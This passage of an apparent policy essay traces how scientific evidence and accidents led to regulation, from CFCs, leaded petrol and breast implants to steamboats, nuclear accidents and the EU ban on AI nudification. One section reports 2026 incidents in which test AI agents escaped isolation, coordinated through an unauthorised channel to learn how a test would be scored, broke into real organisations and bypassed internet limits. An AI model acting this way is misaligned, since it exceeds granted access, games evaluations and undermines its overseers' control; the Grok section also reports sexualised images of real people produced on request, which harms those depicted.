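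The substitutes were less advanced than the commercial explanation can make them sound. According to the campaign group, DuPont had suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected regulation. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after the report on the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to a timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Its commercial interests can hardly have changed much in three weeks, so the new measurements probably account for the timing. The prospect of rules gave companies a reason to develop the substitutes that made those rules easier to accept.

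The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, argues that the 1985 discovery mattered because nearly everything else was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had expert groups, a convention to which governments could add binding limits, and a director, Mostafa Tolba, who was good at brokering compromises. This partly explains how governments negotiated a treaty in about two years. But in March 1985 the same organisation had obtained only a promise of research. The American government was also far from ready. Officials argued over its position throughout 1986 and 1987, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to restrictions.

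### Leaded petrol: teeth, blood and money

The Ethyl ruling of 1976 let the EPA limit lead in petrol without proof of how much of it ended up in people's blood. It was also unclear whether children were harmed by amounts too small to make them visibly ill. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman set out to answer this using baby teeth, because lead accumulates in teeth over several years, whereas a blood test mainly reflects recent exposure.

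Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They gave psychological tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. In 1979 they reported that the high-lead children scored about four points lower on IQ tests, after adjusting for their parents' intelligence, education and other differences. Teachers who did not know the lead levels had also rated the behaviour of 2,146 pupils. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more likely the teacher was to describe the child as distractible or disorganised.

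The psychologist Claire Ernhart argued that Needleman had left too many children out of his study and had not properly accounted for their family backgrounds. In 1983 an EPA panel concluded that the study neither proved nor disproved his claim. He reanalysed the data, and the agency later accepted the results. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Both had served as experts for the defendants in a lawsuit over lead waste. University and federal investigators found errors in his work but no misconduct.

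Replication settled whether lead lowers children's IQ. A single study of 158 children in two towns could not have done so even if it had contained no errors. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. IQ fell by about seven points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per 100 millilitres, and the decline was steepest at the lowest levels.

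The evidence about petrol came from a national health survey that tested the blood of nearly 10,000 Americans between 1976 and 1980. Average blood lead fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per 100 millilitres, while the amount of lead that refiners put in petrol fell by about half. Blood lead and petrol lead also rose and fell together from season to season, which changes in diet or old paint could not easily explain. Part of the decline in leaded petrol had little to do with lead's effects on health, because most new cars since 1975 had needed unleaded petrol to avoid ruining their catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants from exhaust.

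In early 1982 the Reagan administration was considering looser limits on lead. The survey results, along with public protests, helped to persuade the EPA to tighten them instead. The administration required agencies to weigh the costs of major rules against their benefits, so EPA economists analyzed a much larger cut. They estimated in 1985 that it would cost refiners about $600 million in the following year. The benefits would be about $1.9 billion, including $600 million from protecting children's health and $900 million from lower spending on car maintenance. A further $5.9 billion in benefits depended on new research linking lead to high blood pressure in adults, but the other benefits already exceeded the cost.

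The EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 grams by January 1986. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after American doctors and scientists first warned of the danger. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

The EPA's cost estimate was persuasive partly because it included savings on spark plugs and exhausts, which drivers would get whether or not Needleman was right about lead's effect on IQ.

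### Silicone breast implants: when later studies disagree

In 1992 the United States restricted silicone breast implants on much weaker evidence. Companies had begun selling them in the 1960s, before the FDA had power over medical devices, and about a million American women had them. Doctors had reported that some developed diseases such as lupus and scleroderma, in which the immune system attacks the body. The FDA demanded proof of safety in 1991 and judged the manufacturers' data inadequate. In April 1992 its commissioner, David Kessler, limited the implants to clinical studies, mainly for women who needed breast reconstruction. He stressed that the law required companies to show the implants were safe, so the agency did not have to prove them dangerous.

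Case reports could not show that the implants caused disease. If one woman in 10,000 develops an illness each year, about 100 of a million women with implants will develop it every year even if implants are harmless. Doctors and lawyers will hear about many of those women but not about the women with implants who stay well.

Researchers therefore compared women with and without implants. In 1994 a Mayo Clinic team reported on 749 women with implants and 1,498 without. Five women with implants and ten without developed a disease of this kind, so the rates were almost identical. With so few cases, however, the result was also compatible with implants nearly tripling the risk. The team calculated that detecting a doubling in the risk of scleroderma would require 62,000 women with implants, and twice as many without, over ten years. A larger study of nurses in 1995 also found no increase. A 1996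 survey of almost 400,000 female health professionals found a risk about 24% higher, but it relied on self-reported diagnoses.

In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that implants caused such diseases. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy while facing thousands of lawsuits. In November 2006 the FDA allowed two companies to sell silicone implants again and required each to follow about 40,000 women for ten years.

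The restriction had some basis, although it was a poor guide to which diseases implants cause. The 1999 committee also found that implants often ruptured or caused painful hardening of the breast, and that many women needed further operations. The companies should have been able to tell the FDA how often these problems occurred. The law gave them a reason to find out, which a rule requiring the agency to prove harm first would not have done. The restriction harmed women who wanted implants and could not get them for 14 years, and women who had implants and spent years fearing a disease that the implants probably did not cause.

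Later evidence has complicated the verdict further. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, which mainly affects women whose implants have a textured surface. By July 2019 it knew of 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide, most involving one manufacturer's products, which it asked the company to recall. It has required a prominent warning on all breast implants since 2021. A separate analysis of nearly 100,000 women in the follow-up studies found higher rates of some immune diseases than in the general population. The FDA questioned the analysis because the data were inconsistent and many women had dropped out. Dropout is a serious weakness because women who feel ill may be more likely to stay in a study.

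### Chatbots and mental health

Researchers have begun to study AI chatbots in the same way. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI every day. Of these daily users, 32% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms.

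The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it can't show which came first. In its raw counts, 12.5% of people with depressive symptoms used AI every day, compared with 9.6% of those without. Chatbots may make people depressed, or depressed people may be more likely to turn to chatbots. Perlis and colleagues accept that their results fit both explanations equally well. A study of Chinese adolescents, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, supports the second. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

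Following people over time helps to separate the two. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted lower well-being only indirectly. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey spent less time with others and felt worse. Through this indirect link, use one standard deviation higher at the start went with later well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

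The study's subtitle describes AI companionship as predicting lower well-being "through lower human interaction", which is more than the design can establish. The researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so loneliness may have led to chatbot use rather than the reverse. They also lost 63% of the participants, and heavier users were less likely to return.

Only random assignment can rule out such explanations, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it for some of the factors they studied in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on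 it, even after adjusting for their loneliness and dependence at the start. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the trial cannot establish that longer use caused these differences. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial also cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using a chatbot.

Rare, severe harm calls for a different method because it would hardly affect an average. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have made their illness worse, most often by reinforcing delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. These figures don't give a rate of harm, because the records don't show how many patients used chatbots, and doctors may not have asked. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says it does not prove that chatbots caused the harm, but that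 there is enough evidence to regulate them.

The Danish cases are similar to the reports about implants in 1992, which justified demanding safety data but were weak evidence about disease. Kessler could restrict implants because their makers had failed to prove them safe, whereas a company can release a general-purpose chatbot in the United States without proving that it is safe. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots owed more to reports of individual deaths than to any population study.

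### What researchers lack

Needleman could measure a child's exposure to lead without a refiner's help. The best records of chatbot use are on the companies' servers, so outside researchers mostly have to ask people what they remember. Even the basic figures are hard to compare. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts one developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of teenagers.

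The products also change faster than anyone can study them. CFCs and lead did not change from year to year, so researchers could combine decades of evidence. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model less than five months after their paper appeared. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had changed its models between their two surveys. A company can reply that a study describes a product it no longer sells. Sometimes that reply will be fair, but the new version may have the same fault.

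People who have never used AI are becoming harder to find. Perlis and colleagues surveyed adults in the spring of 2025, and 54% said they never used AI, so a comparison group still existed. But daily users were younger, richer and better educated than other people, and adjusting for such differences becomes less reliable as the people who avoid AI become more unusual. Some people who say they never use AI may also read AI summaries in search engines without thinking of them as AI.

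Researchers studying lead had no unexposed group either, since everyone breathed the exhaust from leaded petrol. They compared children with higher and lower lead levels, then tracked the whole population as the amount of lead in petrol fell. Researchers could make similar comparisons with chatbots if a company withdrew a feature in one country before another, or if only some states set an age limit, but they would have to start measuring before the change. The American health survey began testing people's blood in 1976, when most of the lead was still in petrol. Without those early tests, it could not have shown that blood lead fell along with petrol lead.

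## Accidents and disasters

The cause of an accident can be clear within hours. When a steam boiler explodes and kills passengers, for example, nobody needs a comparison group to establish what killed them. Accidents also get the attention of the public and the government without a researcher's help. Many still don't lead to a change in the law, and the number of deaths is a poor predictor of which ones will.

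### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for crises and disasters, but also for powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. He had proposed a narrower definition in 1997, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes as the standard one in research on disasters. Under this definition, the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must fall mainly on one area or group. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to prepare their explanation in private.

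Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract. His definition excludes some enormous crises. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press but did not meet the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and the danger grew over weeks.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes affected Congress differently. Seismologists and engineers had organised themselves to press for research and safer buildings, and each earthquake gave them another opportunity. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so hearings after a hurricane dealt mostly with relief for the victims.

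Attention also fades once people see what a remedy would cost. If a subject already divides the public, each side uses the disaster to promote its own account of the cause, as happens after school shootings in the United States. Governments may respond by giving more money to existing programmes without asking why they failed. DeLeo and colleagues add that single events seldom create an opportunity to change policy. Officials are more likely to act after seeing the same failure several times.

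Congress had been arguing over oil spill laws for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The resulting spill ended the deadlock, and in August 1990 the United States adopted the Oil Pollution Act, which requires new tankers to have double hulls.

### Steamboat boilers: two laws, one of which worked

Steamboats carried much of the trade of the American interior from the 1820s, and their boilers often exploded, usually at or near a dock. The engine drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so when the boat stopped, the pumps stopped too. The crew kept the fires burning to save time. As the water level fell, the fire heated bare metal and weakened it.

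Congress considered boiler safety after each notorious steamboat explosion. In 1824 the Aetna exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and a boiler bill failed in the House. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, but another bill failed in 1832. By 1838 exploding steamboat engines had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*.

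The Senate had already passed a steamboat safety bill when the Moselle's four boilers exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, killing about 150 people. The House then passed the bill, which became law on 7 July. The law required inspections twice a year but did not define a safe boiler. Inspectors earned only the $5 that owners paid for each inspection, which gave them a reason to be lenient. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains that federal judges had to appoint inspectors with no financial interest in making steamboats, but most people who understood the machinery had such an interest.

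Congress passed a second, stricter law 14 years later, 33 days after the wreck of the Henry Clay. At least 70 people died in the wreck on 28 July 1852, when the boat had been racing another down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level, which revealed weaknesses they could not see. The law also capped the working pressure, required licences for engineers and pilots, and made the government pay for inspections. Congress probably did not work out such technical rules from scratch in a month.

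*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates deaths per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. Its figures imply that explosions killed about 1,190 people from 1845 to 1852 and about 580 from 1853 to 1860. Travel grew by more than 70% between the two periods, so the death rate fell from about ten to three per 100 million miles. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter of the law boasted that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. This was at most a slight exaggeration, since the estimates imply about ten deaths from explosions in all of 1853.

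Some of the decline in explosions had causes other than the law. Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s, and around 1850 owners began to install pumps that kept working while the boat was stopped. To allow for this, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. Explosions per mile from 1853 to 1860 averaged about 60% below the projection, so the second law probably saved lives. They found no measurable effect from the first law, passed in 1838, which would count as a success if the only measure were whether Congress had passed a law.

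Congress responded most slowly to the deadliest steamboat explosion. In April 1865 the Sultana blew up near Memphis, killing about 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people aboard, who were mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The boat was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, in breach of the 1852 law. Congress did not create a central inspection service until 1871. The Sultana exploded less than two weeks after President Lincoln's death, whereas the Henry Clay had sunk close to New York, with wealthy and prominent passengers among the dead.

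### Three Mile Island: strict rules after little harm

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation left the plant and nobody died. But officials contradicted one another, and about 140,000 people left their homes. Twelve days earlier, *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened.

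The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every American reactor, so it did not need a new law to act. In May 1979 it ordered the operators of reactors similar to the one at Three Mile Island to keep them shut until they had made changes. In August 1980 it issued a rule that made a plant's operating licence depend on an adequate emergency plan, including for people living within about ten miles. The rule proved expensive for the owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, who had spent more than $5 billion on it. The county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant never operated commercially.

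The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. Its experts visit plants and compare their performance, which embarrasses the owners of badly run plants. The institute is private, but its members knew the NRC could shut a plant if self-regulation failed.

Other countries sent observers, studied the American findings and revised their own training and emergency plans. They did not negotiate a treaty. The radiation had not harmed any of them, and the accident had revealed faults in American supervision that the United States could correct on its own. From 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reviewed the safety of plants, but only when a government invited it.

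### Chernobyl: a treaty about warnings

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. No treaty obliged the Soviet government to warn its neighbours, and they lost time they could have used to protect people and food. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international warning system.

The IAEA could start at once because both sides in the Cold War belonged to it. It had also published voluntary guidelines on warnings and emergency assistance in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had a text to work from. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that on 21 May its board ordered a group of government experts to draft two agreements. States adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

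The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could endanger people in another country. It took effect on 27 October 1986, after three states had agreed to be bound by it. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* sets up a system for requesting help, although each state decides whether it can provide any.

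Neither convention regulates how a state designs or runs its reactors. Chernobyl's reactor had a dangerous design, and the Soviet Union had others like it. Engineers modified them, but the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it led to rules for reactor operators that were much stricter than the two conventions that followed Chernobyl. A duty to warn neighbours placed little burden on governments, and they could accept it without letting foreigners inspect their plants.

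### Fukushima: the same rating, but no treaty

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Some governments wanted regular international inspections. An early draft of the IAEA's response would have committed states to "periodically invite peer reviews" of their plants. The later version only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily, as Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reported.

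The IAEA's board adopted the post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan in September 2011. Canada called it "timid" (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan*, 2011). France, Germany and other countries also wanted it to go further, while the United States, China, India and Pakistan opposed compulsory outside inspections (Eco-Business, *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*). In 2012 the members of the 1994 nuclear safety treaty set up a group to consider amending it (AFP, *Post-Fukushima meeting calls for more work on nuclear safety*, 2012). Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on plant design, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

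Fukushima and Chernobyl both have the top rating, seven, on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but that rating has no upper limit on severity. Japanese regulators estimated in 2011 that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, and winds carried most of it over the Pacific. The shared rating is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that severity doesn't affect how strict the resulting restrictions are. If Fukushima had contaminated farms in several countries, their governments might have insisted on stricter rules.

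National rules are the better evidence against severity as the explanation. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut its reactors and introduced much stricter standards in 2013, and Germany closed plants that had not been damaged, so governments evidently took the accident seriously. But the international duty to give warning already existed, and the remaining issue was foreign inspectors, over which governments had disagreed for decades.

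### The AI incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems and had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

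On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation* found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test would be scored, rather than stealing the answers.

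More incidents came to light at OpenAI and other companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

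The Hugging Face attack meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the public learned about it in stages, first that it had happened, then who was behind it, and only six weeks later how many agents took part. OpenAI knew of its role before legislators did. The cause was unusually well established for an AI case, because OpenAI accepted responsibility and outsiders examined the evidence. Doubt about the cause therefore cannot explain why Congress has not acted.

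### The response in Washington

The companies responded before Congress did. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training. These measures burdened the companies, but each could end its pause whenever it chose.

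In August the White House described a voluntary security framework to a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for its release. The organisation Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

Senator Hawley wrote to OpenAI in September, announcing plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the attack. He called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked 16 questions, to be answered by 1 October. LaCasse reports that, according to people familiar with the Senate negotiations, Jacob Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. The talks had begun before he resigned, but the claim suggests that the attack alone had not created enough pressure.

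California's governor signed two laws on AI safety checks the same week. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. The other requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits the law covers. This second law is binding on auditors but not on the companies whose agents had escaped.

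By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reports followed three days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

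Trump signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety. These resemble the checks that nuclear operators adopted after Three Mile Island, but no federal agency can shut down a frontier model if the companies' checks fail.

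On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it was not a response to that disclosure. It could still matter more than the letters and the accord, because the FTC can already act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, and companies that breach its orders can face heavy penalties.

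AI was an important issue in the November elections, which the Democrats won. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote, according to Lau and colleagues. The question combined the two issues, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue AI agents. Members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus in the House. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to work out the cause quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

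By 4 December the incidents had not led to any binding federal rule on the safety of AI models, and members of Congress still had not agreed on a bill. The November rule on rented chips is binding, but it resulted from the Megaspeed scandal and covers who may use the chips, not what the models do.

### Too small, or too soon?

Congress may not have acted because the incidents did too little harm. They were intrusions into computer systems, with no known deaths, and most happened during tests that the companies could stop. A voter who has never heard of Hugging Face has little reason to feel threatened by an attack on it. The accident at Three Mile Island, by contrast, frightened residents enough that they packed their cars.

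The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to strict rules even though it killed no one. The United States had a regulator with power over every reactor at the time. No federal agency has similar power over frontier models, so a binding rule on their safety probably needs a majority in Congress and the president's signature. An accident of the same size would therefore probably have less effect on AI than on nuclear power.

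The other explanation is that Congress has not had enough time. Earlier accidents led to binding rules at very different speeds:

| Accident | Binding rule that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moselle, April 1838 | First US steamboat law | 10 weeks |
| Henry Clay, July 1852 | Second steamboat law | 33 days |
| Sultana, April 1865 | Central inspection service | Almost 6 years |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | US rule on emergency plans | 17 months |
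| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two international conventions | 5 months |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | No new treaty | More than 15 years so far |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No federal rule by early December | Almost 5 months so far |

Five months is well within this range, and the Oil Pollution Act took more than three times as long. But the table makes accidents look more effective than they are, because most of its rows are well-known cases that led to a rule. The short intervals are also misleading. Congress passed the second steamboat law 33 days after the Henry Clay sank, but 28 years after the Aetna exploded.

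The fastest responses came when negotiators already had a text that most of them could accept. The Senate had passed its steamboat bill before the Moselle exploded, and the IAEA already had guidelines on warnings. In 2026 senators had a draft but no agreement on it. More time will help only if they reach agreement, and public attention may fade before they do. Polls suggest it had not faded by the autumn. In a September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

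It is too soon to conclude that the incidents have failed to produce a law. The small amount of harm probably explains why Congress did not set aside its usual disagreements within weeks, but it does not rule out a later law. If the new Congress has still passed nothing by December 2027, 17 months after the attack, the delay will be longer than the one after the Exxon Valdez spill, and lack of time will be a much weaker explanation.

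## Records of misuse in AI products on the market

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a company's own test. Half a year earlier, ordinary users had done harm with Grok, a chatbot already on the market. The scandal led to the EU's nudification ban, the clearest case so far of documented AI misuse resulting in a binding restriction.

### Grok's images of real people

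Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owns the social network X. Anyone on X can mention Grok's account in a post and get a reply that everyone can see. On 29 December 2025 X launched a feature that altered photographs on request, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Users soon replied to women's photographs with instructions such as "put her in a bikini".

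Two days after the launch, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok made about 312,000 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

### Three counts

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images and classified them with one of Google's Gemini models. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published estimates on 22 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures.

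| | Bouchaud, AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues, The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised images of women | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
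| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The CCDH's total has little sampling error. A random sample of 20,000 images should give the true share to within about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images in a total of three million. The estimate for children is less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and calculated that Grok had made about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

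Mistakes in classification could matter more. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, which can confirm a share of about half only to within ten percentage points. Age is especially difficult to judge from a picture. The Gemini model identified about 400 of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or under. He checked these by hand and found 30 young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his collection, compared with the CCDH's 0.5%. The CCDH used a broader definition and covered a later period, so both figures could be right.

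None of the three counts measured consent, because a picture can't show whether the person in it agreed. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary, still describes all three million images as non-consensual. Bouchaud found that about 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else. This indirect evidence makes it likely that most of the people pictured had not agreed, but the figures also include users who were only asking Grok a question.

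The CCDH has reason to dislike Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. However, the Times reached a total in the millions using a different method and a narrower definition, so readers don't have to trust the CCDH to accept the scale of the problem.

### Regulators act under existing law

French authorities extended an existing investigation of X to include the deepfakes, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 12 January Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general followed on 14 January.

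X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10% by then. The nudification ban could not have caused this fall, because it had not yet been adopted. Grok's separate website and app still produced sexual images, and 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January.

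Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This places responsibility on the user rather than the tool's maker, and EU law came close to doing the same. The Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks it creates, but AI Forensics noted that the act did not cover Grok's own website and app. The AI Act required companies to mark synthetic images but not to prevent them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead negotiations on the bill amending the AI Act, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law" and viewed the bill as an opportunity to fill it.

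### From the scandal to the ban

Spain proposed a ban to the other member governments. Their comments from February appear in a Council of the EU document (2026). Belgium supported the aim but wrote that it "should not justify delaying the planned progress of the Digital Omnibus", officials' name for the bill. Members of the European Parliament were pressing for their own ban.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May, according to Newswav's *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026). The Parliament then approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The deal came four months after AI Forensics published its count, and the ban began to apply seven months after the deal.

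### What the ban forbids

Jarovsky (2026) quotes the new rules in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Nobody in the EU may sell, launch or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider (a company that puts a system on the market) breaks the rule if it intended the system to make such material. It also breaks the rule if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, can be made without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that comes to light.

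Suppose a company sells an image editor to advertisers. If anybody can upload a photograph, type "remove her clothes" and get a nude picture, the company can't excuse itself by pointing to its terms of use. If the editor normally refuses, and one expert gets such a picture after rewriting part of the software, the company has probably complied. The outcome is less clear if the editor refuses 99 requests out of 100. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply before the guidelines are final.

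Users break the rule only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. Someone who asks for a holiday picture and unexpectedly gets a nude one does not break it.

The test for providers makes the ban much easier to apply than a rule based on injury, because an authority can examine the product and its safeguards without having to find a victim or show that a particular picture did harm.

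The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter a profitable business.

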